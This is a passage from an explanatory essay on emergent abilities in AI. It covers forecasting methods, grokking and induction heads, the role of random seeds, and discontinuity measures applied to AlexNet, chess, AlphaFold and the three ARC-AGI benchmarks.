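One response is to forecast without assuming a particular curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on the records of many open models. It predicts a model's later accuracy from that model's accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks its mean error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. These errors can't be compared directly with Owen's much larger 18 points, because they come from different forecasting problems. Some tasks hardly change as models grow, which makes accuracy on them easy to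 predict.

### Forecasting from models that fail

Emergence is hardest to predict when every existing model scores at chance, as in the original definition, because almost any future curve is consistent with those scores. Snell and colleagues looked for an earlier signal by fine-tuning models, or training them further on examples of the task. They found that fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher pre-training loss, and therefore at a smaller scale, than models that only see a few examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning data, this happened at even smaller scales.

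They describe a model's score as flat until its pre-training loss falls to a point *E*, after which it rises in a straight line. For *D* fine-tuning examples, they fit

*E* = *k* (log *D*)^α + *C*

They fine-tune weak models on different amounts of data, estimate *k*, α and *C*, and then reduce *D* to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting *E* is a forecast of when an ordinary model will begin to succeed.

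To test this, they made the forecast using only saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter model from OpenLLaMA, an open family of models, and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true point. (A nat is a unit of loss. When loss falls by 0.1 nats, the probability the model gives to the right next token is about 10% higher, on average.) The table shows how far ahead the method worked, measured as the compute of the first model to beat chance divided by the compute of the strongest model the forecast needed.

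| Benchmark | How far ahead, in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

A factor of four gives little warning when developers sometimes increase compute tenfold between models. An error of 0.1 nats can also correspond to a large difference in model size. In a separate forecast, the researchers predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters. The largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion, and the difference in loss between the two was only 0.15 nats. Nobody could check that prediction, because Meta never trained the larger model. The method also predicts only when improvement will begin, and provides little information about how fast it will be afterwards.

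van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, published in November, report much longer forecasts. They make a benchmark easier by giving the model part of the solution. One method shows the model the beginning of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden. A third lets a stronger model that has seen the solution influence the choice of each token. A small model that scores zero without help may score 10% with a small hint and 40% with a larger one, and these scores provide a trend to extrapolate.

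If *C* is the logarithm of model size or compute and *H* is the amount of help, their formula is

score = max( *F*, *B* + (*A* − *B*) σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃) )

Here σ is the logistic function, *F* is a floor, and *A* and *B* are the upper and lower limits of the S-curve. In this formula, giving a model more help has the same effect as making it larger. The researchers fit the formula to small models given many levels of help, then set *H* to zero and *C* to the size of the large model.

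Their best test used Delphi, a series of models that differ mainly in scale. The method predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 percentage points of the true score, 25.9%, using only models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth as many. An ordinary curve fitted to the unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the researchers included models trained with up to 10²² operations. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

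The ordinary curve is a weak comparison here because it is based on almost no information. For one model family, the curve used the two smallest models to predict a score of nearly 100% on problems from the AIME mathematics contest, but the true score was 12%. The forecast with hints was off by only 3 points. Even so, an error of 4 points is small for this field.

The forecasts were retrospective, however, and the main comparisons leave out families in which even the largest model scored zero. A forecaster wouldn't know in advance which families those were, and would need the method to predict zero for them. The forecasts' accuracy on Delphi also depended on training several copies of most models, because results vary between training runs. With only one copy at each size, the mean forecast error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The method also needs a correct worked solution to every problem,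 so it can't forecast success on problems that nobody has solved.

A good forecast of this kind also applies only to larger models trained the same way. Of the five model families that van Adrichem and colleagues studied, Delphi is the only one explicitly built on a single training recipe to study scale. Commercial developers change their data and methods between models. Such changes helped Google's Minerva pass 40% on MATH with far fewer parameters than the benchmark's creators had extrapolated.

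## Can learning itself be abrupt?

A graph of scores against model size compares finished models, so it can't show how any one of them acquired an ability. To study that, researchers save copies of a model during training and test each copy. In some of these experiments, a model's performance on a task hardly changes for most of the training run, then improves within a short stretch.

### Grokking

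Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported the most extreme case in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer (the design behind most language models) with about 400,000 parameters on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Their numbers wrapped around at 97, and their tasks included addition and division. The model received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn how the numbers were related only from the examples.

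In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, the model trained on half of all possible division problems. Within 1,000 steps it answered nearly all of these correctly. On the other half, it was still close to guessing after 100,000 steps and needed almost a million to get nearly all of them right. Someone who stopped the run at step 50,000 would have concluded that the model could only memorise. The researchers called the late improvement grokking.

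They chose the settings of that run to show how late the improvement can begin. With more training examples, accuracy on old and new problems tended to rise together. With fewer, the delay grew quickly. On one task, when the model trained on 25–30% of the examples, each percentage point removed made the typical delay 40–50% longer. At that rate, removing five points would make it roughly five to eight times as long.

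### Progress before the jump

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a model does before such a jump. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers as on a 113-hour clock, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon memorised those pairs but could add the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

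They then took the finished model apart and found that it adds by rotation. It turns each number into an angle, adds the angles for *a* and *b*, and compares the total with the angle for every possible answer *c*. Leaving out some weighting factors, the score for each answer is

score(*c*) = Σ cos( 2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113 )

where the sum runs over five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right answer every cosine equals 1, so the score is 5. The model needs several values of *k* because a single one can't separate all the answers. With *k* = 14 alone, an answer that is too high by 8 would score 0.998, almost the same as the right one. With all five, it scores only 1.4.

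To confirm this, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the model's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the model do much worse. Keeping only those five reduced its loss by 70%.

This gave them two measures to apply to the copies saved during training. Restricted loss uses only the five frequencies to measure how well the rotation method works by itself. Excluded loss leaves out those five frequencies and measures how well the model still does on its training problems, which it can then solve only from memory.

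| Passes through the data | Loss on new problems | Inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | The model memorises the training problems |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises, as rotation gradually replaces memory |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | The model loses what it had memorised |

The model had therefore built most of the rotation method before it got better at new problems. The last phase depends on weight decay, a training rule that pulls parameters towards zero. Rotation needs smaller parameters than memorising, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar rule, these models never learned to add new pairs.

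However, nobody could have used these measures to forecast the jump during training, because calculating them requires the five frequencies, which were known only from the finished model. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no way to predict when the jump would come and that their measures apply to one small task.

Grokking also happens outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on image, language and molecule tasks, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. But grokking requires unusual conditions. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that in typical large-scale training, results on new data closely follow results on the training data. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that language models develop their internal representation of numbers smoothly from the start of training, perhaps because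 they are continually trained on varied text instead of a small fixed set of examples.

Improvement can also be sudden without a long delay. When Nanda and colleagues provided enough training data, the delay disappeared, but the loss on both the training problems and new ones still fell sharply at the same time.

### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found an abrupt change in ordinary language models. An attention head is a component that lets a model use earlier tokens to predict the next one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" appears again, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely. It relies on another head in an earlier layer that records, for each token,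 which token came before it.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. A large difference means the model makes good use of what it has just read. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the total loss curve had a visible bump. Because the measure is based on loss, all-or-nothing scoring can't have caused this jump.

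One-layer models, which can't normally form induction heads, showed no such jump. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that one layer was enough, these models improved too. Removing the heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the benefit they got from earlier text. The evidence for large models is weaker because it is mostly correlational and comes from only about 15 saved copies of each model.

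In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that on a simplified task, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the text's length. Doubling the length would roughly quadruple that time.

### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

Apart from that early bump, a language model's total loss usually falls smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how this could happen even if the model learned every skill abruptly. They assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most often needed skills first, and that the frequency of need follows a power law. If *k* is a skill's rank, the share of predictions that need it is

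*p*ₖ = *k*^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. If each skill reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it is needed, then after *n* skills the remaining loss is roughly proportional to *n*^−α. (The remaining loss excludes the part that no amount of learning could remove.)

With α = 1, 61% of predictions depend on the most common skill, 15% on the next, and 0.07% on the thirtieth. If a model learns a skill after seeing a fixed number of examples of it, quadrupling the data doubles the number of skills it learns. The table applies this to two imaginary benchmarks. The broad one has a question on each of the 100 most common skills, and the narrow one has a question on each of the 21st to 40th most common.

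| Relative amount of data | Skills learned | Remaining loss | Broad benchmark | Narrow benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.8% | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 20 | 3.0% | 20% | 0% |
| 16 | 40 | 1.5% | 40% | 100% |
| 64 | 80 | 0.8% | 80% | 100% |

The loss roughly halves in every row and does not reflect the jump on the narrow benchmark. Learning the thirtieth skill lowers the remaining loss only from 2.06% to 1.99%, but the model's answers to every question that depends on that skill go from wrong to right. On this account, BIG-bench tasks with high breakthroughness need one skill or several of similar rank, while tasks that improve steadily need skills of very different ranks.

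Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks to test the idea. In each subtask, the model had to tell whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an even or odd number of ones. Some subtasks appeared far more often than others, following a power law. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. These drops came at different times, and the total loss fell smoothly. Because the dataset was designed to fit the theory, the result shows that the mechanism can work, but not that language has the same structure.

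The evidence from real language is less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of different-sized models from Pythia, an open family of language models, on about ten million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that the tokens that improved at several sizes depend on several skills, but concede that it might be simpler to treat the improvement as fundamentally smooth. The theory is hard to refute on this point because enough small steps can approximate any gradual curve.

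*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looks for abrupt steps in learning by breaking the loss down by example and by the direction in which the model's parameters are moving, then grouping examples that improve at the same time. In a model learning three-digit addition, ordinary loss curves separated the examples only by digit position, while the new method also picked out those that require carrying a digit. A single loss curve can therefore hide distinct skills. But the method dates a breakthrough to the moment when improvement accelerates most, and even a gently bending curve has such a moment, so finding one doesn't prove that the model learned the skill abruptly.

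### Two clusters of results

Michaud and colleagues had only one model of each size, and they acknowledge that some of the sharp drops might be noise. To rule this out, researchers have to train the same model many times with different random seeds. The seed is a number that sets the model's starting parameters and often the order of its training data.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters. Some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, and the others mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high.

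Suppose a successful training run scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score rises steadily, from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%, but the most common score jumps from 5% at the two smaller sizes to 90% at the two larger ones. Researchers who trained one model of each size would probably see a sudden leap, and might have seen it at a different size with other random seeds.

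The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a loss-based measure, so the scoring rule did not cause them. Highly successful runs appeared suddenly when the models went from two layers to three, which suggests that the task requires a minimum size. But most runs at that size still failed, so a researcher who trained only one model at each size could easily have missed the threshold.

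To test a real benchmark, they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter language model, and reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values. They then trained it further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times with different seeds. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to zero on the benchmark. At 10%, the scores formed two clusters, one near zero and the other at 25% or above. At more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above 25%. A model three times as large reached the same range with only 10% of its data from MMLU.

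Since guessing earns 25%, the main difference between the clusters was whether a model had learned to answer in the required format. This is good evidence that chance can determine whether a model acquires one narrow skill that every question needs, but much weaker evidence about whether models acquire knowledge of law or physics in the same way.

### Larger models in 2026

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, repeated the test on ordinary language models, using ten seeds for each of five Pythia models from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. The probability of the right token stayed very small for much of the run, then jumped between two consecutive saved copies of the model, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The jump came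 at a different time for each seed, and in some small models it never came. It came earlier on average in larger models, and it occurred in all ten seeds at both 160 and 410 million parameters.

They also found a likely cause. They took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the copy saved just after the jump and put them into the copy saved just before it. The earlier copy could then do most of what the later one could. They tested one prompt at a time because the jump comes at slightly different points for different prompts, so an average over many prompts would look less abrupt.

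Models can learn skills in a consistent order even when the timing is random. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed 91 simple tasks through the training of nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models learned to copy text first and to do arithmetic with several steps late. The order was similar in all the models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and they usually learned simple tasks before tasks that combined them. But the study tested each model at only about 20 points in training, too few to show how sudden each improvement was. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that the mix of training data determines which phases a model goes through as it learns to compare things, and when. The same phases appeared in models of up to 32 billion parameters.

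Evidence is mixed on whether seeds still matter at these sizes. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the benchmark accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly between seeds, even when the data came in the same order. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a model with 3 billion parameters had average benchmark scores of 54.0%, 54.3% and 54.5%, but the estimated effect of a new training method on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that late in training, the predictions of larger models with different seeds grow more alike, while those of smaller models never do.

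Luck probably has less effect on the average scores of larger models. But three runs can't rule out occasional failures. If one run in ten failed to learn a skill, three runs would all succeed 73% of the time.

### Plateaus in reinforcement learning

Abrupt improvement also occurs in the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models with 4 and 14 billion parameters made almost no progress on some programming tasks for a long time, then quickly learned to solve them. The word "grokking" is a little misleading here, because these models improved suddenly on the training problems themselves, whereas grokking is a sudden improvement on new problems long after a model has mastered its training problems.

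Rewarding only fully correct solutions should produce a plateau. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and each round of training doubles its odds of success. Its success rate stays below 10% for ten rounds, then passes 90% within another seven. Steady growth in ability produces the same S-curve on a benchmark.

A model may also improve without any change in its success rate. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses training on a mixture of short and long problems. In theory, practice on the short problems keeps strengthening skills that the long ones need, even after the model solves every short problem. During that time, its success rate would stay at 100% on short problems and near zero on long ones.

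### From toy models to frontier benchmarks

Experiments on toy models can show that a smooth loss curve doesn't prove that learning is gradual. But researchers chose most of the tasks in these experiments for being simple enough to analyse, so the results can't show what share of its abilities a frontier model learns abruptly.

Whether a benchmark score can jump suddenly depends on how much the benchmark's items have in common. Suppose a benchmark has 200 items that depend on 50 unrelated skills, four items for each, and a model has an even chance of having learned each skill. Its score would typically vary by about 7 points from one training run to another. If all 200 items depended on the same skill, the score would be either 0% or 100%. Answering in MMLU's format is a shared skill of this kind. Questions from unrelated sciences might share a less obvious one, such as completing a long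 calculation without a mistake.

Even a real jump during training may not show up on a graph of released models. In large models, the change that Olsson and colleagues found took up only 1–2% of training, near the beginning, so every finished model had already been through it. But a jump between two releases might partly reflect a lucky random seed. Outsiders can't check this, because training a frontier model hundreds of times would cost far too much.

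Abrupt learning is a more immediate problem for developers who test models for dangerous abilities during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that if an ability can appear after a little more training, tests on an earlier copy offer limited assurance about the finished model. A model's internal mechanisms may develop gradually even when its behaviour changes suddenly, so a measure like restricted loss could in principle give a warning. But Nanda and colleagues could build that measure only after working out how a finished model performed a single kind of addition.

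## When does a jump break with the past trend?

When a score jumps between two releases, outsiders can calculate how far ahead of the past trend it is. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) makes this calculation for technologies from pyramids to chess programs, to find out how surprising a sudden advance in AI would be.

### Measuring a jump in years

The measure converts progress into years at the earlier rate:

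discontinuity = (new value − last value) / past rate − years since the last value

Suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years, but they took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

Because the formula subtracts the time that has passed, catching up after a long stall doesn't count as a discontinuity. If nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero. AI Impacts (2019) calculates the past rate from the first and last points of the current trend. A researcher judges where that trend began and whether it is linear or exponential, and reconsiders both as new data points arrive.

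AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100 years, so the example falls just short of large. It also calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation of it would include the new value.

Of the 38 trends AI Impacts examined, 20 had a substantial discontinuity, 15 had a large one, and 12 (32%) had at least one that was both large and robust. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight. The first atomic bombs were around 4,500 times as strong as TNT, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

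AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats the 32% as a loose upper bound on how often technologies jump. Even in this sample, only 1.4% of new data points were large, robust discontinuities.

How far a jump departs from the past trend can depend heavily on which curve is used to extend that trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the Great Eastern, a British steamship that weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. The ship was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the steeper curve that naval ship sizes had been following.

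A jump may also come from crossing a threshold in something other than what is being measured. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed didn't count towards the Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Benchmarks can have similar entry conditions, such as MMLU's required answer format.

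### AlexNet and chess

AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, convinced much of the field to adopt deep learning. The best error rate in the first contest, in 2010, was 28.2%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. The 2011 winner got 25.8% of the images wrong, and AlexNet got 16.4% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calculates the jump for three forms of the error rate. The table shows the steps in each calculation.

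| Form of the error rate | Change, 2010 to 2011 | Change, 2011 to 2012 | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage wrong | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3 years |
| Logarithm (base 2) of the percentage | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 years |
| 1 divided by the percentage | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6 years |

AI Impacts considers the last two forms more natural, because gaining a percentage point is harder when few errors remain. All three discontinuities are under ten years, but they depend on a single earlier step. If the 2011 winner had got 27% wrong, they would have been 8, 10 and 14 years, so a moderate break remains possible. A jump of three years was still enough to change the field.

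Chess has a much longer record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another and gives them Elo ratings. The gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump in these ratings between 1984 and 2018 equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. Even steady progress has to pass the best human at some point, and the public saw this as a sudden event when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

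The largest jump in the chess ratings came in 2008 and equaled four years of progress at the past rate. That year the Swedish association moved some programs to faster computers, just as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, appeared. Other rating lists, which hadn't changed their hardware, also jumped, but by about 120 points less. The average program on the Swedish list gained roughly the same amount, so part of the jump came from the new hardware.

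### Go and protein folding

Go isn't among the case studies, but DeepMind published ratings from a tournament between its AlphaGo and other programs in 2015. GNU Go, one of the leading programs of the mid-2000s, was rated 431. Crazy Stone, the best of the other programs, was rated 1,929, and AlphaGo, running on one machine, was rated 2,890. If Go programs took about nine years to improve from GNU Go's rating to Crazy Stone's, they gained some 165 points a year. At that rate, AlphaGo's lead of 961 points over Crazy Stone equals almost six years of progress. If the previous best was a year old, the discontinuity was about five years. A version of AlphaGo with 176 graphics processors instead of eight was rated 3,140, which adds only another year and a half.

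Later results are more informative than a crude trend drawn from two points. DeepMind rated its 2017 program, AlphaGo Zero, at 5,185, a gain of about 1,000 points a year from 2015. Ratings based on games between related programs may exaggerate the gain, but AlphaGo still looks more like the start of faster progress than a single leap.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a stronger candidate for a break with the past trend. Every two years, teams in the CASP contest predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and receive a score from 0 to 100. On the hardest proteins, the best team's median score stayed at about 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. AlphaFold scored about 59 at CASP13 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 at CASP14 in 2020.

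The earlier trend was so flat that the formula divides by a number close to zero. The 2018 result was 36 years early if the earlier rate was half a point a year, but between seven and eight years early if it was two points a year. How early the 2020 result was depends on whether AlphaFold had already started a new trend. AlphaFold 2 was about one year early at the pace from 2016 to 2018, but 12 to 17 years early at the average pace since 2006, which was between one and a half and two points a year. The proteins also change from one contest to the next, so some of the variation in scores comes from the difficulty of the test. The most reasonable reading is a moderate discontinuity, but CASP's earlier trend wasn't clear enough to call it robust.

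### Why benchmarks fit the measure badly

A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, whereas explosives had room to become thousands of times stronger. If a score has been rising by 10 points a year, a jump from 0% to 100% equals only ten years of progress at that rate, and a jump from 40% equals at most six. Scores on FrontierMath rose by about 50 points a year, so no model could have been more than two years ahead of the trend. No jump can reach a 100-year threshold on a benchmark where scores were rising by more than one point a year.

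Measuring a jump in years of progress at the past rate is a problem when a benchmark's scores have hardly moved, as CASP shows, because any real advance then equals an enormous number of years. A benchmark that saturates quickly has only a handful of early scores to define the trend.

Log-odds remove the cap by stretching the scale near 0% and 100%. But the result then depends heavily on what one assumes about scores near zero, as the ARC-AGI benchmarks show.

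### o3 and the first ARC-AGI

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no specialist knowledge, and most people find them fairly easy.

Language models were very bad at ARC-AGI tasks. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmark, reports that scores rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Other methods did better but also seemed stuck. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) notes that the best score of any system was still around 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold since 2020.

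In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The table compares the size of the jump to the lower score with several versions of the past trend.

| Past trend | Discontinuity |
|---|---|
| GPT models, 0% to 5% in four years | 56 years |
| The same in log-odds, treating 0% as 1% | 9 years |
| The same in log-odds, treating 0% as 0.1% | 3½ years |
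| Best achievable score, 49% in 2020 to 55.5% in 2024 | 12 years |
| Record score during 2024, 33% to 55.5% | under 1 year |

The last two rows use figures from *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on that year's competition, in which the record rose to 55.5% just before o3. The report states that basic brute-force search could have reached 49% in 2020, so the 34% plateau partly reflected how little effort people had made. These scores come from a different hidden set of puzzles than o3's, so the comparison is approximate.

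The 56-year figure is the right order of magnitude only for how far o3 was ahead of a straight line through the GPT models. It also leaves out o1, which OpenAI had first released three months earlier and which already scored well above GPT-4o. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), models that work through a puzzle in a single chain of reasoning typically level off at about 30%. If o1 scored near that level, the 71-point jump from GPT-4o to o3 was two jumps, of about 25 and 46 points.

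### How much of o3's jump was compute?

The cheaper run made six attempts at each puzzle, at a cost of $26 per puzzle, and the expensive run made 1,024, at $4,560. These costs are ARC Prize's later estimates, based on the price of a similar model; the *ARC-AGI-2* paper used older estimates of $200 and $20,000. The reported totals work out to about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both runs, so the extra money paid for more attempts rather than longer reasoning. It raised the score by 12 points. Most of the jump remains if the expensive run is excluded.

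But $26 a puzzle was also expensive, since ARC Prize could pay a person about $5. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 is a better comparison, because it used less computing than the preview. It scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, so its lead over GPT-4o was between half and two thirds of the preview's 71-point lead. On the straight-line GPT trend, that is still a discontinuity of 28 to 37 years.

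The released model was also a different model from the preview, adapted by OpenAI for chat and images. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but had not trained the released model on them directly. There is no way to tell how many of the missing points were due to compute and how many to these other differences.

ARC Prize overstated its case when it argued that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced such results. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, got GPT-4o to about 50% on the public puzzles by having it write thousands of short programs for each one and keeping those that reproduced the examples. An older model with a large budget and a program to check its work could thus close much of the gap between 5% and o3's score. o3's advance was that it could do the search itself, without a person designing one for this kind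 of puzzle.

The price then fell quickly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of 80 papers, lists a score of 90.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 a puzzle, about a year after the o3 preview had needed $4,560 a puzzle for a slightly lower score. The survey attributes this 390-fold saving mostly to fewer parallel attempts rather than better algorithms. Fewer attempts can't fully explain the result of a smaller model on the same list, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which scored 84.7% at $0.17 a puzzle, nine points above o3's cheaper run at less than a hundredth of the cost. A plot of only the scores available for a few dollars a puzzle would show a very steep climb from 2024 to the end of 2025, toward a level the o3 preview had already reached at a much higher price.

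By November 2026, ten entries in ARC Prize's *Results* shared the top score of 98.5%.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released a harder version in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules. The released o3 scored under 3% on it. The table shows some of the later results, with costs where ARC Prize or the system's developers reported them.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
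| April 2025 | o3, medium setting | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| Late 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | not given |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | not given |

Using more compute could again bring high scores sooner. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that made many calls to GPT-5.2 and chose among the answers. It scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle, though failed calls probably raised the cost.

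Scores rose from near zero to near the maximum in 19 months, but none of the steps could count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. Between o3 and GPT-5.2 Pro, the best score rose at about 77 points a year. Even a jump from GPT-5.2 Pro's 54.2% to 100% the next day would have been only seven months ahead of that trend.

The annual competition gives a cleaner comparison because entries have to run offline on limited hardware. ARC Prize reported 24% for the best entry of 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner scored 91.25% in December 2026 and that four teams passed 85%. At the first year's pace, that 67-point gain would have taken almost three years, so it came a little under two years early. Entrants couldn't have achieved it by spending more on computing.

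They could, however, use much better open models. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard within twelve hours on four modest graphics processors. The entry fit an open model with 176 billion parameters onto this hardware, had several agents write and test programs for each puzzle, and had another agent revise their answers. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices rather than any one of them. A jump on the leaderboard can therefore come from many ordinary improvements combined in a single entry.

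### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games. A model sees a grid of coloured squares and a set of allowed moves, and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score for each level compares the number of moves the model needs with the median for people who completed that level.

This scoring makes progress look more sudden. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that testers stop a model after five times the human median number of moves, and that this hardly affects scores because credit falls so steeply with extra moves. If credit fell with the square of the number of moves, a model that needed five times as many as a person would get 4% for the level. A model can go from failing a level to completing it inefficiently with almost no change in its score, then gain most of the points when it becomes efficient. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra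 on ARC-AGI-3* observes that frontier models tend to be all-or-nothing on these games. Once they understand how a game works, they usually play it about as efficiently as people do.

The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% at launch. Newer models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July. On 2 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes that the model writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories.

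Many reports compare the 99.9% score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the two scores come from different test setups. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that preserving reasoning and compressing histories tripled the older model's score. If the score had also tripled on the hidden games, GPT-5.6 would have reached about 23%, and the harness would account for 15 points of the apparent 92-point leap.

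A more elaborate harness could do even more. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 then scored about 99% between them, weeks before Astra's release. Developers can study these public games while designing a harness, so the result is weaker evidence than a score on hidden games. But it still makes it hard to argue that no earlier model could master such games.

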